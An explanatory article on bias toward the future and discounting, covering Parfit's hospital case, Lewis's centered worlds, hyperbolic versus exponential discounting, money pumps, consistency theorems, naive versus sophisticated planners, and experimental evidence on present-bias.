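# Bias toward the future and other preferences that depend on the present moment

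## Preferences that depend on what time it is now

People care about when things happen to them as well as what happens. Most would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, and many would rather have a treat this week than the same treat next year. These preferences depend on where the event lies relative to the present, so what people hope for can change as time passes, even if they learn nothing new. Such preferences are *now-indexed*, meaning that they concern whether an event is past, soon or far off. A *calendar-indexed* preference concerns the date of an event and stays the same whatever time it is now. Philosophers also call now-indexed preferences centered or tensed, and calendar-indexed ones uncentered.

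Philosophers since Plato have asked whether a rational person would have preferences that depend on what time it is now. Economists and psychologists also study some of these preferences, because they affect how people save, eat and become addicted.

### The hospital case

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984). Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where he has come for an operation that is completely safe and always works. He cannot have an anesthetic because the surgeon needs his cooperation. He has had this operation before and remembers the pain. Because the pain is so severe, the hospital now gives patients a drug afterwards that removes their memory of the last few hours.

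Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unable to remember going to sleep, and asking a nurse whether he has had his operation yet. She knows the facts about two patients but has forgotten which one he is. One had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday, and the other will have one hour of it later today. While she goes to check, Parfit hopes he is the first patient. He would be greatly relieved to learn this, even though it would mean nine more hours of agony in his life as a whole. He thought most people in his place would strongly prefer the same, and would make it true if they could. Psychologists have since tested this prediction, with mixed results.

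The drug makes the comparison between past and future pain fair by removing Parfit's memory of the operation. If he could remember yesterday's operation, the memory might itself be painful, and it would be hard to tell whether he minded the operation or the memory. A person who expects pain this afternoon believes it is coming and can imagine how bad it will be, but has nothing like a memory of it. Without the memory, Parfit can likewise only believe that yesterday's operation happened and imagine how bad it was.

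Parfit argues that the amnesia does not explain why people dismiss the past pain, because nobody dismisses a future pain on the ground that they will forget it. Someone who already knows that she is about to die still minds learning that her death will hurt. He also gives a version in which the patient remembers suffering for a long time yesterday but not for how long. Either the suffering lasted five hours and the operation is over, or it lasted two hours and one more hour will follow today. Parfit again hopes that it lasted five hours.

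Parfit argues that people can have real preferences about the past, even though they cannot alter it, because they often want what they know they cannot bring about. The Pythagoreans wanted the square root of two to be a rational number, which not even an omnipotent god could arrange. Some desires also apply to past and future alike. Parfit imagines that he has written to a dying friend to ask her forgiveness. A week later, he does not know whether she has received the letter or is still alive. He wants the letter to reach her before her death, and he wants this equally whether the two events are past or still to come. That desire is about the order of two events, whereas his desire in the hospital is about where one event stands in relation to now.

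### What the relief is about

In his 1959 paper *Thank Goodness That's Over*, the logician Arthur Prior gave a short argument that attitudes like the patient's hope cannot be restated in terms of dates, for example as a hope that the operation fell on the 3rd of the month and not on the 4th. Someone who says "Thank goodness that's over!" is not thanking goodness that the thing ends on Friday, June 15, 1954, even if that happens to be the day of the remark. A student may have known for weeks that the exams end on June 15 and felt no relief. Nor does relief require knowing the date. Prior said that half the time he had forgotten it and had to look it up to write a check, yet he could still say, and mean, that something was over. He also considered whether the speaker might be glad that the ordeal ends at the same time as the remark, but he saw no reason why anyone would thank goodness for that.

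Prior was arguing against a thesis about language, that a tensed verb is only a tenseless verb with a date attached. His example is compatible with quite different views about time itself, including the view that time really passes. Parfit (1995) remarked in an interview that this view can seem to justify caring more about the future.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, built the point into a theory of what desires are. Most philosophers took the object of a desire to be a proposition, which for Lewis means a set of possible worlds, each a complete way for things to go from the beginning of time to the end. As he wrote, Lewis had a tedious chore ahead of him, the year's graduate admissions, which he knew would end the following Wednesday. That evening he would sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He wanted something as he wrote that he would still want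 on Wednesday evening, when he would finally have it. Lewis argued that this could not be a proposition. The proposition that admissions end on that Wednesday is as true of his world on Monday as on Wednesday, and on Monday he knows it and has the same tastes, but he is still discontented.

So what he gets on Wednesday evening must be something he lacks on Monday. Lewis's answer is that he gets the *property* of being located after the end of admissions. This property belongs to a time-slice, meaning a person as they are at one moment. Lewis thought that knowledge works the same way. His insomniac knows that he spends the night of 13–14 February 1978 lying awake, and lacks no relevant fact about the world, yet at 3:49 a.m. he still wonders what time it is.

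Philosophers often put this proposal in terms of centered worlds, an idea that Lewis found in W. V. Quine. A centered world is a possible world with a marked person and moment in it. Moving the mark from Monday to Wednesday gives a different centered world, although every event in it is the same.

The hospital case shows why the mark matters. In one world Parfit has the ten-hour operation yesterday, and in the other he has the one-hour operation today. If we put the mark two days earlier, either operation is still ahead of him, and he would hope for the short one, which would involve less pain and also come a day later. Today he hopes for the long one. His ranking of the two worlds has reversed, but his underlying desire, which is roughly to have as little pain as possible still to come, need not have changed.

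Lewis held that decision theory needs very little revision to accommodate these preferences. The agent assigns probabilities and utilities to centered worlds instead of worlds, and everything else stays the same. Nolan (2005) objects in *Selfless Desires* that people also rank outcomes in which they do not exist, and that Lewis misdescribes such desires by treating them as desires to have some property. This objection seems to have little bearing on cases like the hospital, since the patient exists in both outcomes and is asking only about his own pain.

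### Time weights

A little notation makes these distinctions exact. Let the *time weight* w(k,t) be how much a person at time k cares about a unit of pleasure or pain that occurs at time t. Let u(t) be the amount of pleasure at t, with pain counting as negative. Then the value that the person at k places on a whole life is

V(k) = Σ w(k,t) · u(t),

with the sum running over all times t, past ones included. Only the ratios between weights matter: doubling every weight that a person has at k leaves all their preferences at k unchanged.

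*Time neutrality* is the case in which w(k,t) is constant. Parfit describes an imaginary man, Timeless, who comes close to it. A reminder that he once had a month of agony distresses him as much as the news that he will have one. A time-neutralist holds that rationality requires time neutrality. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life was a prominent part of the common notion of rationality. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, Scheffler (2021) replies that Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong about the common notion, because most people have robust preferences that conflict with such equal concern.

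For a now-indexed preference, w(k,t) depends only on t − k, the time from the present to the event, which is negative for past events. For a calendar-indexed preference, it depends only on t, the time of the event.

Pure calendar-indexed preferences are rare, but Podgorski (2025) gives a clear example in *Rationality and Time Bias*. His character Garfield wants to avoid pain more strongly on Mondays than on other days, though it feels no different to him then. He would choose an operation without anesthetic next Tuesday over the same operation with anesthetic next Monday. If the anesthetic would remove five-sixths of the pain, this choice means he gives Monday pain more than six times the weight of Tuesday pain. He has the same attitude to past pain. When he hears about an accident that hurt him as a child, which he no longer remembers, he is glad that it fell on a Tuesday and not a Monday.

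The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much weight three people put on an hour of pain. The future-biased person gives past pain a twentieth of the weight of future pain, and Garfield weights Monday pain by a factor of seven.

| | Monday's pain, seen from Sunday | Monday's pain, seen from Tuesday | Wednesday's pain, seen from Sunday | Wednesday's pain, seen from Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
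| Time-neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Future-biased | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Garfield | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

How much weight Garfield gives a pain depends on the day it occurs, never on the day he considers it. To a future-biased person, the date of a pain doesn't matter in itself, but the pain matters less once it is past.

Some people fit neither pattern. Another of Parfit's characters is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays but not on past ones, so his weights depend on both the day of the week and what time it is now. People's weights may also change with age. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, suggests that he may have cared less about the past in 1980, when he was young, than he did in 2020. Lattimore and Hutter, in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, criticize the standard economic model for not allowing discounting to change with the agent's age. Writing the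 weight with two separate times, k and t, rather than only the distance between them, allows for these cases.

Three now-indexed patterns have names of their own:

- *Near-bias* means that the weight falls as an event lies further in the future.
- *Future-bias* means that an experience at a given distance in the past has less weight than one at the same distance in the future. Someone with this bias prefers pains to be past and pleasures to be future.
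- *Present-bias* means that what happens now has more weight than anything past or future.

A person can have one of these biases without the others. Someone who cares equally about every future day and hardly at all about the past is future-biased but not near-biased. If a person's concern peaks at the present and falls off equally toward the past and the future, that person is near-biased and present-biased but not future-biased.

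Parfit's case can now be expressed as a calculation. Suppose that every hour of the operation hurts equally, that each hour yesterday has weight p, and that the hour later today has weight q. The long operation then counts as 10p of pain and the short one as q, so the patient prefers the long operation exactly when p is less than a tenth of q. In the version without amnesia, a weaker bias is enough. The patient compares 5p with 2p + q, and prefers the five hours when p is less than a third of q. Someone who gave past pain a fifth of the weight of future pain would prefer the five hours in that version but the short operation in the original.

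At the extreme, p is zero. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, call this absolute future-bias, meaning that no amount of past pain could outweigh the smallest future pain. Parfit's description of himself comes close. He said he was completely indifferent to the worst suffering he could remember, which lasted three days in 1979.

### Pure time bias and its look-alikes

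These definitions concern *pure* time bias, a preference based only on when an experience happens, not on other factors that tend to go with its timing. In ordinary life, timing and these factors are hard to separate.

A preference for having good things sooner is most often confused with a response to uncertainty. Dinner tonight at a favorite restaurant is a nearly certain pleasure. A voucher for the same dinner in a year is less certain, as Podgorski observes, because by then the restaurant may have closed or the diner's tastes may have changed. Hardly anyone thinks it irrational to prefer tonight's dinner for that reason, which is a judgment about probabilities. The dispute is about whether it is rational to still prefer tonight's dinner if next year's would be equally certain and equally good.

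Dread can hide near-bias. Parfit imagines choosing between painful treatment now and treatment in a year, when new equipment will halve the pain. Suppose he also cares half as much about pain a year away. The later treatment then counts for only a quarter as much as the immediate one, so he should prefer to wait. But if he waits, he will spend the year dreading the treatment. If that dread counts for more than three-quarters as much as the immediate treatment, he will have the treatment now, at twice the pain, and an observer could easily conclude that he has no near-bias.

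Memory causes a similar problem. The survey article *Bias Towards the Future* points out that remembering an ordeal can be unpleasant and remembering a pleasure can be pleasant. Someone who cares only about the future might therefore want less pain in their past, so as to have fewer bad memories later, and would look less future-biased than they are. Parfit's amnesia drug removes this complication but makes the case rather strange.

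A harder case is someone who wants a life that gets better as it goes on, and so would like the pain early and the pleasure late. This can look just like future-bias when the early part is already over, but the two differ when the person is asked again at another age. Someone who wants an improving life wants the bad parts first whether they are twenty or seventy, while a future-biased person's ranking depends on which parts are still ahead. Podgorski sets preferences for an improving life aside because they concern the order of events. They also do not fit the formula for V(k), which adds up moments one at a time and so leaves out the overall shape of a life.

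People can also care about dates for ordinary reasons. Callender borrows an example from the economist Robert Strotz, of a man who wants champagne on his birthday and cares much less for it the day after. The man wants to celebrate his birthday, which doesn't require a strange attitude to time. Strotz's model therefore includes the birthday in the champagne's utility and uses a separate discount weight for the distance from now.

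Philosophers disagree about how much depends on finding pure cases. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Preston Greene interprets the time-neutralist's complaint as covering any preference that rests even partly on mere distance from the present. On his view, near-biased people who have several other good reasons for wanting something soon still make a mistake if they also give any weight to nearness itself. This seems right as an account of what neutralists believe, but in practice it is still difficult to find out whether a given person gives nearness any weight.

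### Two vocabularies

Philosophers call these preferences near-bias and future-bias. Economists call the first future discounting or delay discounting, and Callender calls the second "past discounting". He avoids the word "bias" because it suggests a fault before anyone has shown one. The philosophers' terms are also easy to misread, since a person with future-bias may care very little about the distant future.

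The two fields also seem to disagree about what is rational. Many philosophers hold that near-bias is irrational and future-bias is not. Greene and Sullivan (2015) call this a hybrid position in *Against Time Bias*, but they reject it and defend complete neutrality. Economists often allow near-bias as long as it takes a particular mathematical form, and they mostly ignore the past because no one can make choices about it.

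Callender thinks much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "temporal neutrality", which can mean that an event's distance from now should make no difference, or that its date should make none. A constant weight satisfies both demands. Garfield satisfies only the first, since he never cares where the present is. More surprisingly, Callender argues that the form of near-bias that economists approve of, in which concern shrinks by the same fraction for each further day of delay, also satisfies the first, because the present moment cancels out whenever someone with this bias compares two dates.

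## How discounting the future makes plans reverse

The form of near-bias that economists approve of, in which the present moment cancels out, is called *exponential discounting*. If δ is the fraction of concern that remains after each further day of delay, the weight at time k on a later time t is

w(k,t) = δ^(t − k).

For two future times s and t, the ratio of the weights is δ^(t − k) / δ^(s − k) = δ^(t − s), which does not depend on k. As both events come closer, their weights grow in the same proportion.

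*Hyperbolic discounting* reduces weight steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. The usual formula is

w(k,t) = 1 / (1 + κ(t − k)),

where a larger κ means less concern for the future. With κ = 1 and time in days, something that happens today has weight 1, tomorrow 1/2, and the day after 1/3. Putting a treat off from today until tomorrow halves its weight, but putting it off from tomorrow until the day after removes only a third. If the treat is already a hundred days away, one more day removes about one percent. The ratio between two dates now depends on how far off they are, so it changes as they approach.

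### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show how hyperbolic discounting can reverse a plan. A man multiplies the value of a future reward by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay measured in days. On Monday, he knows that on Tuesday he will have to choose between receiving 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. The table shows how much he values each option on Monday and on Tuesday, alongside the values for an exponential discounter with a daily factor of 0.6.

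| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, judged on Monday | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Hyperbolic, judged on Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Exponential, judged on Monday | 9.6 | 10.8 | 30 |
| Exponential, judged on Tuesday | 16 | 18 | 30 |

On Monday the hyperbolic discounter hopes he will wait for the 30, but on Tuesday he takes the 16. He has learned nothing in between that he didn't already expect. This is *dynamic inconsistency*: ranking the same options differently at different times without any new information.

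Impatience alone does not make plans reverse. An exponential discounter with a daily factor of 0.5 is impatient enough to take the 16, but he already prefers it on Monday, when he values it at 8 and the alternative at 7.5, so he does not change his plan.

When Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential formula in 1937, he stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, as Miller and Yampolskiy point out. Economists did not adopt it on the basis of evidence that people discount this way. However, some ordinary circumstances do produce exponential discounting, without pure near-bias. At an interest rate of 5 percent, 100 today exchanges for 105 in a year or 110.25 in two years, so each further year of delay reduces the present value of a payment by the same fraction. A constant risk of dying has a similar effect, since each further day reduces the chance of being alive to enjoy something by the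 same fraction.

### A money pump

A trader could profit from the hyperbolic discounter's change of mind. Suppose the discounter holds a ticket that pays 16 on Tuesday. On Monday the trader offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1, payable at once. The discounter values the tickets at 8 and 10, so he accepts. On Tuesday the trader offers him the original ticket back for a fee of 0.5. The discounter now values the Wednesday ticket at 15 and the Tuesday ticket at 16, so he accepts again. He ends up with the ticket he started with and is 1.5 poorer. If the trader comes back every week with new dates, the discounter will lose 1.5 every week.

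Philosophers and economists call a series of trades like this a *money pump*. The trader could charge anything below 2 on Monday and anything below 1 on Tuesday. The exponential discounter with a factor of 0.6 would also pay up to 1.2 for the first exchange. But on Tuesday he values the Wednesday ticket at 18, so he would not exchange it for 16 even without a fee.

The pump works only if the man does not foresee the second trade. If he expected to swap back on Tuesday, he would realize on Monday that his fee would gain him nothing. He might still pay up to 2 for a Wednesday ticket that he could not exchange, because then he could not reverse Monday's plan on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether preferences that can be exploited in this way are irrational.

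### Which weights keep plans consistent

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) showed that exponential discounting is the only form of discounting by delay under which plans never reverse. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended this result to an agent whose discount weights may change in any way as it gets older. The agent receives a reward at each step, and at each time it prefers the plan with the highest weighted sum of rewards still to come. Its weights are consistent if, in every possible environment, the plan that is best by its early weights is also best by its later ones.

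Their theorem is that weights are consistent exactly when, for each later time k, there is a positive number α_k such that

w(k,t) = α_k · w(1,t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, the weights used at each later time must equal the original weights on the times that remain, all multiplied by the same factor. That factor can change as time passes.

Rescaling is enough because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best. Rescaling is also necessary. If the weights at k are not a rescaling of the original ones, then there are two remaining times whose weights have one ratio at the start and a different ratio at k. When the agent chooses between a reward at one of these times and a reward at the other, and the ratio of the rewards' sizes falls between those two ratios, the agent will plan to take one reward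 and later prefer the other. The choice between 16 and 30 is an example. Wednesday's weight is 2/3 of Tuesday's when judged on Monday and 1/2 of it when judged on Tuesday, and 16/30, or about 0.53, lies between them.

An agent with inconsistent weights might never meet a choice that makes it change its plans, because the definition of consistency covers every possible environment. Lattimore and Hutter also proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by changing its plans, as measured by its original weights. The limit depends on the total difference between the weights it uses at different times, so small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in exponential weights, cannot do much harm.

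The theorem makes it easy to check the two kinds of preference from the previous section. If weights are now-indexed, then w(k,t) = f(t − k) for some function f, so the weight on time t is f(t) at time 0 and f(t − 1) at time 1. Consistency requires a number α such that f(t − 1) = α · f(t) for every t ≥ 1. Applying this repeatedly gives f(t) = f(0)/α^t. With δ = 1/α, this is exponential discounting, f(t) = f(0) · δ^t, which is Strotz's result. Caring equally about all future times is the special case δ = 1.

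If weights are calendar-indexed, w(k,t) depends only on t, so the condition holds with α_k = 1 whatever the weights are. Garfield gives pain on Mondays seven times the weight of pain on other days. This may be peculiar, but his weighting stays the same over time, so it never requires him to revise a plan.

Lattimore and Hutter add that, apart from rescaling, all consistent weights depend only on the calendar date. This includes exponential weights, because δ^(t − k) is δ^t multiplied by δ^(−k), and δ^(−k) is the same for every t. In choices about the future, an exponential discounter therefore behaves exactly like someone who cares less about later calendar dates.

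Even a hyperbolic curve causes no reversals if it stays attached to a fixed date. Suppose that on Monday the man gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3, and that he keeps these weights when Tuesday comes. He will still be comparing 8 with 10, so he will wait for the 30. His plans reverse only if he restarts the curve each day. The same is true of limited horizons. Someone who cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and not at all about later days, has consistent weights. The weights become inconsistent if the horizon moves forward each day, so that he always cares about just the next few days. Lattimore and Hutter describe such an agent, which puts off collecting its reward forever.

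### Why the past drops out

The condition in the theorem covers only times from k onward. Lattimore and Hutter remark that the weights on earlier times do not affect any of their results, since a choice made at k cannot change rewards the agent has already received. In the formula for V(k), past rewards add the same amount to the value of every available option, so they do not affect how the options compare.

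Suppose a patient had five hours of pain yesterday and must now choose between one more hour and two more hours. If she is time-neutral, she compares totals of six and seven hours. If she gives past pain a twentieth of its full weight, she compares 1.25 with 2.25. The difference is one hour in both cases, so she chooses one more hour either way.

Future-bias ordinarily has no effect on what people choose. Parfit's patient, for example, reverses his ranking of the two operations only once one of them is over, when he can no longer choose between them. The near-biased man's ranking changes while both rewards are still available, so he can act on the change.

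### Naive, sophisticated and committed planning

A person whose weights will change must assume something about what she will do later. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou 2021), a survey of the mathematics of such problems, describes three types of agent that Strotz distinguished. The "spendthrift" does not notice the inconsistency and at each moment follows whichever plan then looks best. The "precommitter" chooses a plan once and binds herself to it. The "thrift" cannot bind herself, so she predicts what she will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. Researchers now usually call the spendthrift *naive* and the thrift *sophisticated*.

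*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) compares the three in an example that again uses 16 and 30. Today a woman can buy a gym membership for 1. If she does, she can exercise tomorrow, which takes 16 in effort, and enjoy benefits worth 30 the day after. On either day she can go home instead and lose nothing by it. She weights future effort and benefits by 1/(1 + delay in days).

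Judged today, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home straight away is worth 0, so the full plan looks best. But tomorrow, exercising will be worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home will still be worth 0.

| Planner | Today | Tomorrow | Value by today's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Buys the membership | Exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys the membership | Goes home | −1 |
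| Sophisticated | Goes home | – | 0 |

The naive woman pays for a membership she never uses. The sophisticated woman foresees that she wouldn't use it, so she keeps her money but misses the benefits of exercise. Only the committed woman carries out the plan that all three prefer today. Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, these ways of planning all lead to the same optimal behavior.

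Committing to a plan requires some way of making sure you follow it, though it need not be drastic. The woman could promise today to pay a friend 2 if she skips the gym tomorrow. She would then lose 2 by going home and only 1 by exercising, so she would exercise and owe her friend nothing. Miller and Yampolskiy give an example with a larger penalty, in which someone who keeps putting off cleaning his room promises his roommate $1,000 if he has not done it by tomorrow. He could also clean half the room today, so that less depends on what he does tomorrow.

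A sophisticated planner who cannot commit herself in advance may still be able to avoid temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models two people walking through a town to get a meal. When they set out, both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut shop, but the shortest route to the cafe passes a donut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes that route, finds the donuts irresistible up close, and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, predicts that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there were no other route, she would go straight to a nearer donut shop, unless she liked the cafe enough to know that she could walk past the donuts.

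In the model, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their own choices. When Alice imagines standing outside the donut shop several steps from now, she assumes that she will weigh the options as she does today, still counting those steps as a delay. Beth resets the delay to zero because she knows that the donuts will then be immediately available.

This matters for anyone trying to infer what people want from what they do. When Evans and colleagues gave their model three walks, two of which ended at the donut shop, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to the walker preferring the cafe. A model that ignored inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The researchers also showed 120 people earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, then asked them to explain Alice's and Beth's routes. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth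 was avoiding it.

Foresight can leave a person worse off. He and Zhou cite a result by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which a sophisticated agent takes an immediate reward too early and does worse in the long run than a naive one. A small change to the Monday example shows how. Suppose the man can have only one of three rewards: 9 on Monday, 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. If he is naive, he compares 9 now with the 30 on Wednesday, which is worth 10 to him on Monday, and decides to wait. On Tuesday he gives in and takes the 16. If he is sophisticated, he knows on Monday that he would give in on Tuesday, so waiting is worth only 8 to him, and he takes the 9. That is the better choice by Monday's weights, but he receives little more than half as much as he would have if he were naive. He and Zhou conclude that there is no uniform standard for saying which type of planner is superior.

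Sophisticated planning can also leave an agent with more than one plan to choose from. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time as a separate player in a game, and look for a plan that no player would want to depart from when their turn came. They prove that at least one such plan always exists under mild conditions. But there can be several, with different rewards, which they regard as a further reason to use consistent weights.

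### What experiments on discounting measure

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Researchers have often inferred from this pattern that people discount hyperbolically and that this makes their plans reverse. More recent work has raised doubts about both inferences.

One difficulty is that most experiments ask people about near and distant payments on the same day. This shows how their impatience varies with delay, but not whether anyone later changes their mind. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to run together:

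- *Stationarity* means that a person's choice between two payments depends on their sizes and the time between them, and not on how far away they both are.
- *Time invariance* means that a person judges payments by their distance from the present in the same way whenever they are asked.
- *Time consistency* means that a person's ranking of two dated payments stays the same as time passes.

Any two of these imply the third. So a person whose choices are not stationary will be inconsistent if their attitude to delay stays the same, but may be consistent if it changes.

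Halevy tested all three with first-year students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and various amounts a week after that. Four weeks later, when the $100 had become immediate, they made the second choice again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 chose exactly as they had before. Only 3 fitted the textbook account, in which a person is always more impatient about immediate payments and changes their mind for that reason alone. Another 25 changed their minds even though they had at first been equally patient about near and distant payments.

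Some of this may have had little to do with attitudes to time. Of the 37 students who became more impatient as the payment came closer, 18 had taken every immediate payment on at least one of the lists, which suggests that they needed the cash. Another 15 students treated near and distant payments differently but stuck to their earlier choices. Halevy suggests that risk could explain this. A student who does not yet trust the experimenter may want money now, but be willing to wait an extra week in a month's time if the payment proves to be available then.

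Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, found a similar inconsistency in a broader population. They tested 413 Danish adults in 2009 and 182 of them again in 2010, and adjusted their estimates for who had agreed to take part. In 2009 the participants showed practically no extra impatience about immediate payments, as exponential discounting predicts. But their average discount rate fell from 10.9 percent a year to 7.5 percent by the second test. Someone whose rate fell that much might at first prefer 3,000 kroner to 3,270 kroner a year later, and then come to prefer waiting. Exponential discounting keeps plans consistent only if the rate stays fixed, because a new rate changes the relative weights of payments at different dates.

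New information can also make people revise their choices. A student who chose to be paid later may now want the money sooner because of an unexpected bill. *Dynamic inconsistency* in the strict sense excludes such cases, but an experimenter often cannot tell what participants have learned between two sessions. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* proves that, for a broad class of preferences, revised choices rule out time consistency only if people *always* reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options. Experimenters rarely observe such uniform reversals.

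It is also unclear whether the hyperbolic curve reflects how much people care about time at all. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether it comes from the difficulty of the calculation. They asked people to value both delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that had been "shrunk", such as $50 reduced by 4 percent 12 times in a row. The shrunken payments have a correct value, which falls exponentially with the number of steps, and participants could lose real money by getting it wrong.

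People made the same kind of error in both tasks. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times, which produces a hyperbolic curve. With shrinking payments, apparent impatience fell over longer periods 86 percent as strongly as it did with real delays. People who valued a shrunken payment less also tended to value the matching delayed payment less, with a correlation of 0.34.

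In further experiments, Enke and colleagues asked participants how sure they were of their answers and gave them some questions twice. When people were certain and answered consistently, their impatience declined a tenth as much as in the other decisions. The researchers conclude that errors of valuation cause at least 90 percent of the decline. That figure is based on a correlation, and confident people may also have different attitudes to time. The shrinking task is stronger evidence because time preference could not affect the answers. The questions about delayed money were hypothetical, but the link with uncertainty also appeared when people chose between real food-delivery vouchers.

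These errors can be mistaken for present-bias. Economists usually measure present-bias with the *quasi-hyperbolic* model, which gives weight 1 to what happens now and β · δ^d to anything at a delay of d. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting, and a lower β means a larger penalty for anything that is not immediate. When Enke and colleagues fitted the model to the shrinking task, they got a β of 0.85, although none of the payments involved a delay. A better test is to move both payments later by the same amount, which keeps the gap between them the same. This lowered people's measured impatience by about 3 to 4 percentage points a year, and the effect was unrelated to how uncertain they were. So there seems to be some real present-bias about money, but much less than the shape of the curve suggests.

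Reviews of the wider literature also find that present-bias about money is small. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting. *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a meta-analysis from Charles University, gives an average of 0.919 across its studies, which rises to between 0.95 and 0.99 after similar corrections. Much of the variation in its estimates comes from differences in method, such as whether the early and late payments were equally convenient to collect.

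For rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues estimated a β of 0.750, and the estimate for real effort fell between those for money and consumption. If two rewards are a day apart and δ is close to 1 over that day, a person with a β of 0.938 would abandon a plan to wait only if the earlier reward were worth at least about 94 percent of the later one. A person with a β of 0.750 would abandon it for an earlier reward worth only 75 percent of the later one. Money may be a poor guide to how people feel about time, because they need not spend it on the day they receive it. The estimate for other rewards is better evidence that people give extra weight to the present, but the true effect may be smaller. Choices about consumption can be as hard to evaluate as choices about money, and Enke and colleagues suggest that similar errors could affect them too.

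## Whether it is rational to care less about one's own distant future

Exponential discounting keeps plans consistent over time, but it allows some strange choices. A man with a daily discount factor of 0.5 gives a pain ten days away about a thousandth of the weight he gives the same pain today. If he must choose between a mild pain today and one a thousand times as bad in ten days, he will choose the later one. Many philosophers think he is irrational to care less about a pain merely because it is further off, even though he never changes his plans.

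### The case for neutrality

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares choosing between pleasures and pains to weighing them on a scale, near and distant ones together. He suggests that near pleasures seem larger than they are, as nearby objects do, so someone who chooses a smaller near pleasure over a larger distant one has measured badly. The economist Arthur Pigou similarly wrote in 1920 that our "telescopic faculty is defective".

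Sidgwick's objection also applies to people who measure correctly. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that a mere difference in time is "not a reasonable ground for having more regard" to one experience than to another. He thought this meant in practice that nobody should choose a lesser good now over a greater one later, after allowing for any difference in certainty. The political philosopher John Rawls, whom Parfit quotes, likewise denied that "mere temporal position, or distance from the present" is a reason to favor one moment over another.

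To set aside factual mistakes, Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. Proximus knows all the facts, thinks clearly and has no wish to be different. He often postpones a pain although he knows this will make it worse.

Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, divides the usual case against people like Proximus into two claims, that their preferences are arbitrary and that they end up worse off. Each claim needs its own support, since an arbitrary preference might do no harm. Latham and colleagues (2024) call arguments about harm "upshot arguments" in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*.

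### The arbitrariness argument

Sullivan defends the charge of arbitrariness in her book *Time Biases* (2018). Podgorski sets the argument out in steps:

1. A rational person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences.
2. How far in the future an experience lies is an arbitrary difference.
3. A near-biased person's preferences respond to this difference.
4. So near-bias is irrational.

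Premise 3 just defines near-bias, so the dispute is about the other two. Here, a difference between two things is arbitrary if it provides no reason to prefer one to the other. Premise 1 permits a preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla, because enjoying one taste more is a reason to prefer it. It rules out the endowment effect, in which people value something differently just because they have owned it for a while. Sullivan thinks the premise explains what is wrong with many such biases, according to *Time Biases*, Campbell's (2019) review of her book.

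Parfit's simple argument for premise 2 is that a pain will be no less painful, when it comes, for being further in the future. He calls this by far the best objection to near-bias. But most people who would want to use it also care more about their own pain than about a stranger's, even though pain is no less painful for being someone else's. If only the quality of an experience could matter, favoring oneself would be as arbitrary as favoring the near future.

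A self-interested person might answer that his own distant pain will hurt him, whereas a stranger's pain will not. Parfit agrees but thinks this shows only that *who* feels a pain and *when* they feel it are different questions, not that one matters and the other doesn't. Podgorski makes a similar point about parents, who do not seem irrational for caring more about their own child's pain than about a stranger's.

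So premise 2 needs more support than the fact that a pain's timing doesn't change the pain itself. A neutralist who favors herself over strangers must hold that she has reason to care more about a pain because it is hers, but not because of when it occurs. Many people find this plausible, but it is close to what the argument was meant to establish. Only someone who gave everyone's pain equal weight could use Parfit's simple argument without this difficulty.

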